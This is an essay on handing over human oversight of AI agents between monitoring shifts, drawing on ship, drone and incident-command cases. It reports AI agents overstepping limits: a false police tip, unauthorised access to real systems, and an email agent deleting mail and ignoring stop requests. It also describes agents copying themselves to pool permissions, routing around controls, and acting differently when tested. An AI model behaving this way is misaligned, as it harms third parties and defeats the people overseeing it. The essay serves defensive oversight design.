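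In one case, the sensitive form was for tips to the police, and the agent submitted a false one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about one of them. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

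The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. In that time, a team on eight-hour shifts would have changed over more than 240 times. An agent in this position could truthfully report that it had completed an example task, so someone would have had to check where the form went. A daily list of every form submitted to an outside website would have made that easy.

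A search of old records can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A reviewer who believed the tests were simulated would have had little reason to look for real victims, just as the frigate's officers had no reason to track a quay.

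Anthropic found three of the incidents after an AI agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, or records of Claude's activity. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company noticed these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for concrete signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The first stage is worth copying on a small scale, because a network address appears in the log whether or not the agent was told, or said, that the work was a simulation.

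### A checking routine for the incoming team

The incoming team should start checking before it hears the outgoing team's account. During the first ten minutes of the overlap, it can draw up its own short lists from the systems that do or control the work. It then compares these lists with the handover record and uses the briefing to ask about any differences. The table applies this to the parcel company's 40 agents.

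| What to list in full | Where to look | What the evening team should find |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions due before the next relief | The scheduler | Agent 12 switches customer logins at 10 pm |
| Credentials about to expire | The system that issues them | Agent 12's key expires at 10:15 pm |
| Monitors and safeguards that are off | Their current settings | The copy checker is off for agents 20–24 |
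| Approvals and prohibitions in force | The system where people grant them | Agent 31 may delete one test database, and agent 26 must not move payroll |
| Messages, forms and payments sent outside | The email server, network gateway and payment system | 1,400 customer emails, a promise to a supplier, and anything missing from the record |
| Actions that failed or were refused, then succeeded another way | The log kept by the harness | Any workaround that an agent did not report |

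Four people have 40 minutes between them for six lists. Software can prepare the lists in advance if it takes them from these systems and not from the agents' notes. The agents should also be unable to edit the logs.

The team needs every item on these lists because a single mistake could be serious. For routine work, a sample is enough. The day team recorded that 71 programs have moved to the new database. Suppose that either seven of the moves or only one went wrong, and that the evening team compares a random sample of the 71 new copies with the originals.

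| Programs checked | Chance of finding a bad move if seven are bad | Chance if one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 67% | 14% |
| 20 | 91% | 28% |

A sample of 20 will usually reveal a common problem but will probably miss a single bad copy. If one bad copy could do serious harm, as with payroll, the team should check that program individually. At three minutes each, two reviewers can finish the 20 checks in half an hour after the relief while the other two handle alerts. The team should choose the sample at random, because people tend to open the easy cases and an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. If one of the 20 is bad, three or four of the 71 may be, so the team should tell the run's owner, Joan Pryce, and check the rest of that agent's programs first.

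A label most needs rechecking when it led someone to turn off a check. Wilk, the day team's leader, called the copy checker faulty after opening three of the 14 copies that had set off alarms. If two of the 14 were damaged, a random sample of three would miss both 60% of the time. The evening team should open the other 11, which would take about half an hour at Wilk's pace. Until it knows whether the checker is faulty, it should also turn the checker back on or have someone check new copies by hand.

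The next labels to check are those that rely on something being absent. Agent 9 has logged no errors all day, which could mean that it made none or that its error log is broken. The team can test the log by giving the agent a harmless command that is certain to fail. If no error appears, the clean log was like the missing speed arrow on the frigate's screen, because it would have looked the same whether or not the agent had made errors.

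Other labels were once true but may no longer be. Pryce approved the deletion of a test database, but another agent may have started using it since. Before agent 31 deletes it, someone should check which programs have connected to it that day.

When the team keeps a label, it should write down what would prove the label wrong and when someone will check again. If the frigate's officers had agreed to stop treating the object as fixed once the gap between it and the shore grew, the relieving officer would have found the gap much harder to explain away. For the copy checker, the entry could read: "Probably faulty. Wrong if any of the 14 copies differs from its original. Open the other 11 by 5 pm."

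## Passing over authority so that exactly one team holds it

The incoming team can take charge once it is satisfied with what it has found. If each team thinks the other is in charge, nobody may act on an alarm. If both think they are in charge, one may restart an agent that the other has just stopped.

When a master comes to the bridge, *Standards regarding watchkeeping* keeps the officer responsible until the change is "mutually understood". This guards against both gaps and overlaps in authority. If the conversation is muddled or a radio call interrupts it, the officer remains responsible. An officer in doubt can carry on and ask, without first having to work out what the master meant. The weak point is that two people can both feel sure they have understood each other and be wrong.

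### A watch that nobody thought they had

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Grounding of Bosphorus* (2014) describes the cargo ship entering the Brisbane River on the evening of 29 October 2013, with a harbour pilot giving the steering orders. The chief mate was the officer of the watch. The third mate, who had the next watch, came to the bridge at about 7:50. At 7:58 the chief mate told him to watch the helmsman, the sailor at the wheel, and went to the chart table to fill in the log.

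The chief mate thought he had handed over the watch by moving away to write the log. The third mate thought he was watching the helmsman until the chief mate came back. The pilot thought the chief mate was still in charge and did not know the third mate was on the bridge.

At about 8 pm the pilot saw the ship swinging to starboard, towards shallow water. He ordered 10 degrees of port rudder, then 20, then hard to port. Each time the helmsman repeated the order correctly but turned the wheel to starboard. The pilot shouted that the helmsman was turning the wrong way, and the third mate swung the wheel back, but the ship ran aground at 8:01. Tugs soon pulled it off with only minor damage.

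The pilots' plan for the passage required the officer of the watch to check the steering orders against the rudder indicator during turns. The chief mate was at the chart table, and the third mate did not know that this check was now his job. Nobody had told him either that the helmsman had let the ship wander off course 25 minutes earlier, so the instruction "watch the helmsman" meant much less to him than to the chief mate.

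A proper handover might not have prevented the grounding. The helmsman's mistake lasted only 35 seconds, and the third mate was standing beside him. The pilot could not easily see the rudder indicator from where he stood and was not using the hand signals his company's guidelines called for. The investigators found only that effective monitoring "may have" allowed someone to step in earlier.

The ship's procedure already included a clear signal for the transfer. The relieving officer had to learn the situation, the traffic and the dangers ahead, and then take over by signing the logbook. ATSB suggests the chief mate may have been so casual about it because he wasn't leaving the bridge, which is what normally makes the change obvious. He meant to stay until the ship berthed half an hour later and then take the watch back. Monitoring teams that overlap will have the same problem every day,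 because an outgoing lead who stays at the desk to help looks like they are still in charge.

The ship's managers later told the investigators that there had been no handover, only a request for help. The chief mate believed otherwise, which suggests that what was said had not settled the matter. The pilots' company added a line to its plan asking crews to tell the pilot before they change the watch or the helmsman. The pilot can then ask them to wait.

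### Steering that moved by mistake

The confusion on the Bosphorus was over who was responsible, but on the destroyer USS John S. McCain it was over the controls. Early on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking a tanker in the busy Singapore Strait. One sailor was having trouble controlling both steering and speed, so the captain ordered the lee helmsman, at the next console, to take over the speed.

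*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how someone moving the speed control also moved the steering to the lee helmsman's console by mistake. The helmsman, who was responsible for steering, found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout, but nobody realised that the lee helmsman had control of it.

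Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* puts the transfer of steering at 05:20:39. The helmsman had been holding a little starboard rudder against the current, and when the rudder returned to the middle, the destroyer began turning to port, towards the tanker. The crew then tried to slow down, but the two throttles were no longer linked, so only the port propeller slowed, which tightened the turn. The ships collided at 05:24, and ten sailors died.

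Sailors at a third steering station, near the stern, then took control. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that this station was already set to 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left as soon as the station became active. A large red button on the bridge would have returned steering to the helm, but the crew believed it would send steering to the stern. Pressing it would probably have avoided the collision, according to the investigators' conclusions, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

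In the normal steering mode, two people had to act before control could change consoles, but the ship was using a backup mode in which one person could do it alone. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that the captain felt more comfortable with the backup mode because it connected the steering to the console more directly, and that crews of similar ships often used it too. It is easy to see why, since a second confirmation is a small nuisance every day and prevents an accident perhaps once in a career.

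The investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training and weak oversight by the Navy. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to move control from one console to another. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console and had not slept the night before. A two-person safeguard would have made it much harder for one tired person to move steering control to another console unnoticed, though it would not have fixed any of these problems.

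### Levers in different positions

Control can also pass to the intended console and still cause an accident, if that console has the wrong settings. At about 3:50 am on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The pilot's control station, at an airfield, had two almost identical consoles, one for flying and one for the camera.

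According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot had taken over from a colleague at 3 am after a normal briefing. The flying console then froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console. On the flying console, one lever kept the fuel valve open in its forward position and closed it in the middle. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. The pilot switched control at 03:32:57 with that lever still in the middle, which cut off the fuel. Four seconds later, a warning appeared that the engine had stopped.

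The checklist called for a pilot in each seat, and for the pilot to match the levers before switching and "be prepared to switch back". He was in a hurry and did not use it. He then had little information about what was wrong, because the camera console's main display did not show engine data and the same tone sounded for every kind of fault. A technician heard the alarm and thought it meant the satellite link was lost.

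The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but not why. He cut the radio link because a drone without a link would climb by itself and follow a set route until someone restored contact. But this drone had no engine power, so it could not climb. It sank below radio range, and nobody could regain control. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A Coast Guard crew had done so in 2004, after a similar mistake with a similar drone.

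After the crash, engineers proposed changing the consoles so that control could not pass between them while their levers were set differently. The investigators had not received enough detail to judge the change, but the idea is worth copying, because reviewers' consoles also have settings that matter as much as a fuel lever. Suppose the outgoing lead's console holds every deletion until someone approves it, while the incoming lead's console, after a test last week, still approves anything that nobody answers within ten minutes. The handover would then remove a safeguard without either lead deciding to remove it.

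### What has to move together

A team has to hand over at least five things when another team relieves it. The table uses the parcel company's 40 agents, the run that Joan Pryce owns, as its example.

| What moves | If neither team has it | If both teams have it |
|---|---|---|
| The power to stop an agent | An agent goes on deleting files while people look for someone who can stop it | Usually harmless, but one team may stop an agent at a bad moment |
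| Pending approvals | A supplier's feed stays down because nobody answers agent 18 | One lead refuses a request and the other grants it |
| The team's credentials | The evening team can see a fault but cannot open the system to repair it | Someone from the day team can still change things from home |
| Alarm routing | The alarm rings on a phone in a locker | Each team assumes that the other is answering |
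| The duty to report | Pryce hears about a data leak from a customer | Pryce gets two different accounts of it |

The credentials here are the ones people use. The agent's own permissions, which can multiply when someone copies or restores it, need separate treatment.

The table also shows that "exactly one" is too strict for the power to stop. Both teams should be able to stop an agent throughout the overlap, because failing to stop one can destroy the customer database, while an unnecessary stop often just wastes some time. Only the lead in charge should approve actions, restart agents or loosen restrictions. Anyone who stops an agent must tell that lead at once, because some actions are dangerous to leave half done. If someone stopped agent 12 while it was switching customer logins, some customers might be unable to log in to either database.

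Alarm routing is the most likely of the five to change hands at a different time from the others, because companies often let a calendar control it. Suppose the evening lead's phone starts receiving alarms at 4 pm, but the teams defer the relief until 4:12 because of a risky deployment. For 12 minutes, the alarms go to someone who is not yet in charge. If 30 alarms arrive at random times over an eight-hour shift, the chance that at least one arrives in those 12 minutes is about 53%. The relief itself should trigger the change in routing, regardless of the scheduled time.

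### How Google hands over incident command

Software companies already transfer authority in the middle of emergencies. When a large service fails, Google puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the response. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability engineering, tells the outgoing commander to brief the successor, by phone or video if they are in different places, and then say, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" The outgoing commander stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges this. Unlike the pilot of the Bosphorus, everyone else working on the incident then learns who is in charge.

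Here the outgoing person speaks first, but in the U.S. Navy's spoken formula the incoming person does. Either version would probably have exposed the misunderstanding on the Bosphorus. The Navy's seems slightly safer, because a tired engineer can answer "yes" to "okay?" without thinking but has to decide before saying "I am taking over."

At Google, the commander also holds every role that he or she has not delegated. If a monitoring team adopts this rule, the lead holds any duty that nobody remembered to assign, such as warning a supplier about a delay. The chapter illustrates the danger of acting without authority with an invented outage, in which an engineer who is not in charge makes a well-meant change and the servers crash. Because the outage is invented, it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

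Google's *Incident Response* describes a real outage in which an engineer in London took command because she had noticed the problem first. After two and a half hours, a dozen people had joined and nobody knew the cause. London normally handed over to Seattle at 10 am Seattle time, but she passed command early to a Seattle colleague with more experience running incidents. She stayed on to lead the technical work. He put someone in charge of communications, who sent out a general call for help. A security specialist answered it and found a promising clue. The outage ended at 12:11 pm.

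The specialist might have joined anyway, so the early handover may not explain the good outcome. But it is a good example of separating command from knowledge, because the person who knew most about the fault kept working on it and everyone knew she no longer commanded the response.

### A transfer sequence for agents

The parcel company could use the following sequence when Tomasz Wilk's day team hands over to Gillian Marsh's evening team. It begins after the briefing and checks, and the evening team takes responsibility in step 5.

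1. Software compares the settings on the two leads' consoles and lists any differences. It refuses the transfer until the leads have resolved them.
2. Marsh pauses and resumes a harmless practice agent with her own login. Wilk sends a test alarm, and Marsh confirms that it reached her phone.
3. Wilk stops granting approvals and goes through the pending ones with Marsh. Nobody grants any more until the transfer is complete.
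4. Marsh writes in the shared channel that she is ready to take the database run, all 40 agents, and names the pending approvals. If she has misunderstood what she is taking, Wilk can see it here.
5. Marsh accepts the run in the software and Wilk releases it. Once both have acted, the software moves the approval rights, credentials and alarms together, and records the time and the two names.
6. Marsh approves a dummy request, which must work. Wilk tries to approve another, which must fail.
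7. Wilk writes that Marsh has the run and that he does not.
8. Marsh tells Pryce and both teams that she is in charge, and when she took over.

The steps should take about five minutes once people are used to them. Teams will be most tempted to skip step 6, but it is the only step that would reveal that Wilk could still approve a payment from home. It is far better for a tester to discover this at 4 pm than for an accountant to discover it a month later.

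Step 5 requires both leads to act, so if Wilk faints at 3:55, he can't release the run. Pryce therefore needs an override that gives the run to Marsh alone, and both teams need to know exactly what it does. The McCain's crew had such a button and were wrong about its effect, so the teams should practice using the override in a drill.

### When a transfer fails halfway

Wilk is in charge until step 5 is complete, just as an officer on watch is in charge until properly relieved. If Marsh's phone does not receive the test alarm, Wilk carries on. After step 5, Marsh is in charge, even if something breaks. She can ask Wilk to take the run back, but he has to accept it through the same steps, so he should not leave before step 8.

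The difficult failures happen during step 5, when the software might move the approval rights and then crash before it moves the alarms. Engineers design payment systems to avoid the same problem, so that a transfer either takes money from one account and adds it to the other, or does neither. The monitoring software should return everything to Wilk if any part fails to move. If it can't, perhaps because it has already cancelled his credentials, he has the responsibility without the controls, like the McCain's helmsman, and Pryce should use the override.

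Lost messages are harder to handle. Suppose Marsh accepts and her connection drops before she sees a reply. She doesn't know whether Wilk has released the run, and if he has, he doesn't know whether she knows. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, because the last one could always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must agree on a time to attack by sending messengers through enemy territory.

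The teams can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to treat the software's record as the authority on who is in charge. Anyone who is unsure checks the record, or phones Pryce if it is unavailable. Until they have an answer, either lead may stop an agent, but neither may approve or restart anything or loosen any restriction. If five minutes pass without an answer, Pryce puts one of the leads in charge.

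Withholding approvals doesn't stop actions that an agent has already scheduled. Agent 12 will switch the customer logins at 10 pm whether or not anyone is in charge. The software should therefore also hold scheduled actions that are irreversible and haven't begun. Actions already under way need more thought, because a fallback can rest on a false assumption. Cutting the drone's radio link would have been sensible if its engine had been working. Cutting an agent's network access is sensible if its work can wait, but not if it has closed the old login system and hasn't yet opened the new one. The team should decide on a safe stopping point for each such action before the relief, while it has time to think.

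### Who may take over

A handover can follow the correct procedure and still put someone unsuited to the job in charge. The Code lets officers refuse to hand over to an unfit relief, and it also requires those in charge of a bridge or engineering watch to hold qualifications for the job. The certificate sets a minimum that does not depend on two colleagues judging each other during the handover.

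A general qualification is not enough when equipment differs. The Predator pilot had 3,571 flying hours, 519 of them on an earlier Predator, but only 27 on the Predator B. The earlier model's console had no engine lever that needed matching. His training records showed that he had not completed the modules on handing over control, either on the ground or in the air. Border officials had verbally approved him to fly only if an instructor was in the control station, but on the night of the crash the instructor was in a hangar across the tarmac.

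The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) recommended training pilots to ensure they could carry out emergency procedures, and keeping a backup pilot within easy reach. After the McCain collision, the NTSB similarly asked the Navy to require sailors to show they could transfer steering and thrust between all the bridge consoles.

Reviewers have no equivalent of a seafarer's certificate, so an AI company has to set its own test. Before leading a shift, a reviewer should show on a practice run that they can stop an agent, refuse an approval that looks reasonable but isn't, take over a run and hand it back. Reviewers should repeat the test when the console changes, since experience with the old one can make them overconfident with the new one. If Marsh is qualified only with a senior colleague present, the software should check in step 5 that the colleague has signed in. The Predator's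 operators were under a similar condition, but nothing enforced it.

### What the EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act will regulate who oversees some AI systems. Article 14, as summarised by Agent Liability EU, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

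The duties under the European Commission's *AI Act* depend on what the system is for. The uses it lists as high-risk include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but agents that copy a parcel company's stock records to a new database probably would not, even though they could do a lot of damage.

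Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amendment kept the duty to assign competent people, which appears in the July 2026 consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

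The two articles don't mention shifts or handovers. Article 26, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that a system's provider has specified. A company can therefore choose its own shift lengths, overlaps and handover wording. But it would be hard to argue that the duty lapses at night or between teams. If a system that rejects loan applications runs for ten minutes while each lead thinks the other is in charge, the company has assigned oversight but nobody is carrying it out. Regulators have not had a chance to test this interpretation.

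Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a list. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* notes. If the watch changes between the two confirmations, the handover record should name the person who made the first, so that the incoming team doesn't count that check twice.

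Companies preparing for Article 26 often treat an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart might show that Marsh runs the evening shift, but not whether she or Wilk was in charge at 4:05 on the afternoon an agent rejected 300 applicants. The names and time recorded in step 5 can show who was in charge then.

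## Allowing for changes the agent makes to itself

The transfer software can record the exact second Gillian Marsh takes over the parcel company's 40 agents from Tomasz Wilk, but what she knows about them dates from 3:50 pm, when Wilk's team wrote its record. The agents kept working while he explained the record to her, so some of it may be wrong by the time she accepts the run.

A ship also changes during a handover. It moves, burns fuel and meets new traffic while its officers talk, but the relieving officer can correct for this. For example, a ship that has steered due east at 15 knots since 3:45 will be about 3.75 miles further east at 4:00. Navigators call this calculation dead reckoning. No similar calculation can update a note that an agent "asks before it deletes anything".

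### The difference in symbols

One line describes how a ship changes from one minute to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here t is the time in minutes, and sₜ is the ship's state at that time, including its position, heading, speed and fuel. The crew's inputs, such as rudder and engine orders, are uₜ, and outside influences, such as wind, current and other ships, are wₜ. The rule f turns these into the state a minute later, sₜ₊₁. It covers, for example, how sharply the ship turns at a given rudder angle and how far it runs on after the engines stop. Officers learn f through training and experience, so a handover can leave most of it out.

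An agent needs two lines:

sₜ₊₁ = fₜ(sₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

fₜ₊₁ = g(fₜ, sₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

The state now includes the programs the agent has moved and the emails it has sent. The inputs are people's instructions and approvals, and the outside influences include replies from other systems and any randomness in the model's choice of words. The rule is how the agent would respond at a given moment with its current memory, instructions, tools, helpers and plan. It has its own t because it can change from one minute to the next. The last symbol, g, is the process that changes the rule, which includes the agent's own actions. If an agent writes itself a note at 3:55 that test databases don't need approval, the same request can get a different response at 4:05 than at 3:50.

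The difference between a ship and an agent depends partly on what counts as the agent's state. If the state includes its memory, instructions and plan, then the agent, like a ship, follows a single fixed rule, because the trained network and the harness normally stay the same throughout a run. The practical difference is that nobody can use the agent's rule to calculate what it will do, the way an officer can work out a ship's turn on paper. Even a reviewer with the agent's entire memory in front of her would have to run the agent to find out what it would do next.

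A ship's rule can also change, for example when the steering gear jams or when shifting cargo makes the ship slower to come upright after a roll. Officers treat these changes as emergencies, whereas an agent changes its own rule as part of ordinary work. A change in w, the tanker's movement, surprised the Helge Ingstad's officers, but their own ship still responded to the rudder as they expected.

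### From a steady course to an agent that edits its notes

A ship holding a steady course is the easiest case, because the relieving officer knows the rule and it doesn't change. Automatic machinery, such as the cooling controller described earlier, is a little harder because it follows different rules in different modes, but the manufacturer chose those modes in advance. Ten two-position switches allow 1,024 combinations, but the relieving engineer has to read only ten switches. An agent's notes are free text, so there is no list of possible settings for the relieving person to check.

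IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* extends the idea of modes to whole cargo ships that can operate partly without people. For each mode, the company should describe which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or software supervise them, and from where. The company should also state when and how the ship may change modes.

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July but is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first gain experience with it. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. Few ships are crewless yet, so there is little practical evidence of how well the rules work.

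People on shore can supervise such a ship in shifts, so this work is the closest thing at sea to monitoring an agent. Several masters may take responsibility during one voyage, but only one at a time. Before a new master takes command from a remote centre, or a remote operator takes over a watch, they should have enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. The Code defines situational awareness much as Endsley did.

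The Code's chapter on watchkeeping doesn't specify how long this takes or give a checklist for it. National authorities may treat the remote centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room, so that the existing watchkeeping rules can apply there too. *MGN 703*, Britain's guidance on remote operators of unmanned vessels, is more specific and calls for overlapping watches so that the two operators complete a comprehensive handover.

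An operator on shore may not know how the ship's software recognises a fishing boat or chooses when to turn. Someone who monitors an agent is in much the same position. But the ship's software should change only when a new version is approved, so what an operator learns from watching it for 100 hours will probably still be true the next day.

When the software changes, IMO expects the company to re-evaluate its description of how the ship operates. If the description changes, the company should also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code gives the example of a remote centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second. This process works for changes that happen a few times a year, but an agent that compacts its context seven times in a shift, and writes notes in between, would change again before anyone could finish assessing the previous change.

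An AI company can still apply the ship rule to some changes by requiring a person's approval before anyone, including the agent, changes the model, the standing orders or the set of permitted tools. It can't sensibly require approval for every note and revised plan, because a long-running agent does its work by writing notes and revising plans. The monitoring team has to expect those changes and find out about them afterwards.

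### An instruction lost through compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of an email agent called OpenClaw (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

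The agent began deleting her email. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent it four messages, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her, but she was not certain it was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. So even the person who had set the agent up, and whose job concerns this sort of problem, couldn't be sure which instructions it was following.

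Suppose she had handed the agent to a colleague just before the compaction, with an entry in the record that it "suggests deletions and waits for approval". The entry would have been true when she wrote it but false after the compaction, even though no one had changed the agent's settings. The colleague would have had no reason to doubt it until emails began to disappear.

Compaction can also add a permission that nobody gave, as in the false approvals that Chu traced. The safest place for an important restriction is therefore outside the text that the agent summarises. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have led only to failed attempts to delete email. This isn't always possible, because the agent may need the same login for permitted and forbidden actions, so the handover record should mark every prohibition that exists only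 in words. The parcel company's record bans deleting old databases, and that ban is much safer if the databases also reject deletion commands from the agents.

### The agent's own handovers

Each compaction is a small handover inside the agent. The next stretch of work starts from what the last one wrote down, just as an incoming team starts from a record. Slack has made this handover explicit in its security investigations, where a new run of an agent gets no message history from the previous run, only the lead agent's journal, a review of the findings and a timeline of events.

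Slack does this partly to save space, but thinks it would be useful even if agents could read unlimited text, because a long history can stop them from responding properly to new information. The timeline also leaves out findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. This removes many invented findings, although Slack acknowledges that one could survive if it fits the evidence better than a true observation. The agent could therefore drop a true but puzzling observation before any person has a chance to pass it on.

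These internal handovers are not timed to people's shift changes. In Slack's published example, the lead agent made eight journal entries in nine minutes, from identifying the event that set off the alert to writing up the cause, so the whole investigation would have fitted inside a 15-minute briefing.

The Tsinghua run described earlier gives a rough idea of the timing for longer jobs. If each of the parcel company's 40 agents compacts its context every 66 minutes, at times unrelated to one another, about nine will do so during a 15-minute briefing. If Wilk's team stays for ten minutes after the relief, about six agents will compact their contexts in that time. The other 34 will have their first compaction under Marsh after Wilk has gone home, when there may be nobody on duty who remembers exactly what the day team told those agents.

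A team can't choose a relief time that suits 40 unrelated schedules. But software can show when each agent last compacted its context, and the team can check the new summary against the standing orders whenever an agent with dangerous permissions compacts. For agent 12, which will switch the customer logins at 10 pm, that check might take a minute or two and would be well worth doing.

### Notes, helpers, schedules and plans

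A note in one agent's memory can change how other agents behave. Suppose agent 7 finds that invoices copy faster with error checking turned off, and writes this in a file that all 40 agents can read. Other agents may then turn it off too, even for work unrelated to invoices. Slack's design has a similar risk, because every agent in an investigation receives the current journal. Wilk's record would still correctly show version 6 of the standing orders in force, but the agents would also be following advice that nobody had approved.

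A new note may also have no effect for some time, because an agent can act on it only after reading it. Similarly, agents 38–40 still follow version 5 of their standing orders because they haven't restarted. A record of memory changes therefore needs to show when the text changed and which agents have read it since.

When an agent adds helpers, a record of permissions can be correct for each one and still misrepresent what they can do together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and makes two modified copies of itself. A checker examines each copy separately, finds the changes harmless, and gives it the original's spending limit. Together the copies can spend 200. Similarly, if one copy may read sensitive data and the other may send messages outside the company, the pair can send sensitive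 data outside the company, which nobody authorised either of them to do.

Cancelling the original agent's permission may not solve this, because a copy that is offline at the time may come back later and present a stored version of it. Zhu and Wang propose keeping a ledger outside the agents' control, so that copies have to share the original's allowance and a cancellation reaches all of them. Their proof depends on every protected action passing through a program that checks the ledger, and a payment made by another route would not be checked. This suggests that a handover should record the total that an agent and all its helpers can spend, as well as each one's limit.

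Agents that can write programs can also make their own tools and schedule them. Agent 14 is one of the 25 that Wilk's record covers in a single line because they had no alerts. At 3:55 it writes a script to tidy up old files and schedules it for 2 am. If Marsh's team listed all the scheduled actions at 3:40, its list is now incomplete, and the team can't tell that from reading it. Stopping agent 14 at midnight might not prevent the tidying, because the scheduler is a separate program and would still start the script.

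Changes of plan make forecasts wrong. The officers who change a ship's voyage plan are also the people who hand it over, but an agent can change its plan without telling anyone. Agent 7 was due to finish copying invoices at about 6:15 pm if its speed held. If it decides at 3:57 to copy customer addresses first, the invoices will be late, but an alert for slow copying won't go off if the agent's speed stays the same.

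Software can find many of these changes, including new files, helpers and scheduled actions, by comparing a list from 3:50 with one from the moment of relief. It can also find a new plan if the agent keeps its plan in a file. Compaction is harder to check because nearly every word of the context changes. A person or another AI model has to check whether the summary preserves the meaning of the orders.

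### Controls that stop working while switched on

A restriction on an agent can stop working even if that agent has not changed. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes an imaginary delivery system in which some agents plan routes, others check them, and others send out the vehicles. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Later the checking agents learn to save and reuse good routes, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. When the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep going there on saved routes.

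No agent has broken a rule, and deliveries are faster than before. The control still withholds new routes, as it did on the first day. Han and Boyle call such a control "operable but ineffective". A relieving engineer who finds a valve shut can usually assume that nothing is flowing through the pipe, but someone taking over the monitoring of these agents can't make the same assumption about the control, because the agents have created a way around it.

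Han and Boyle also define what it means for a restriction to work. A restriction J has to meet two conditions:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the highest probability, across the ways the agents might adapt, that the forbidden outcome still happens within a set period. The supervisor will accept a risk of at most ε. Service is the amount of useful work that continues, and the supervisor will accept no less than u. Shutting down every agent easily keeps risk within ε, but service falls below u. When the agents learn to reuse routes, risk rises above ε, even though the supervisor can still withhold routes at any time.

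The same thing could happen at the parcel company. Agent 26 must not move payroll, so suppose the day team has blocked its access to the payroll database. On Tuesday another agent copied the staff records for use in a program that prints delivery rotas, and put a note about the copy in the shared files. Agent 26 could now build a new payroll from that copy. The entry "payroll access blocked" would still be true, and checking the setting would confirm it.

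The team therefore has to test the setting's effect as well as check the setting itself. For example, it could put a dummy employee in the old payroll, ask for the record to be moved, and check whether it reaches the new database by any route. Han and Boyle make a similar point about the delivery system. Its speed and compliance look the same whether or not the control works, and only a request to close a region shows whether it does.

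They also recommend writing down the assumptions behind each control and the events that should prompt a new check. For payroll, the entry might read, "Works only if the old database is the sole source of staff records. Test again if any agent copies them." This is more useful to Marsh than "blocked", because she can recognise the event that would make the assumption false. If the entry said only "blocked", she would have to test every control at the start of every shift.

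A control may also work even if the records aren't good enough to show it. If the log omits that one agent has passed its authority to another, the team can't tell whether the second agent can get around the control. Han and Boyle suggest adding monitoring, making a narrower claim or falling back on another restriction that the team can justify. They don't think the agents' own reports about who has authority are sufficient evidence, since the control is supposed to restrict those same agents.

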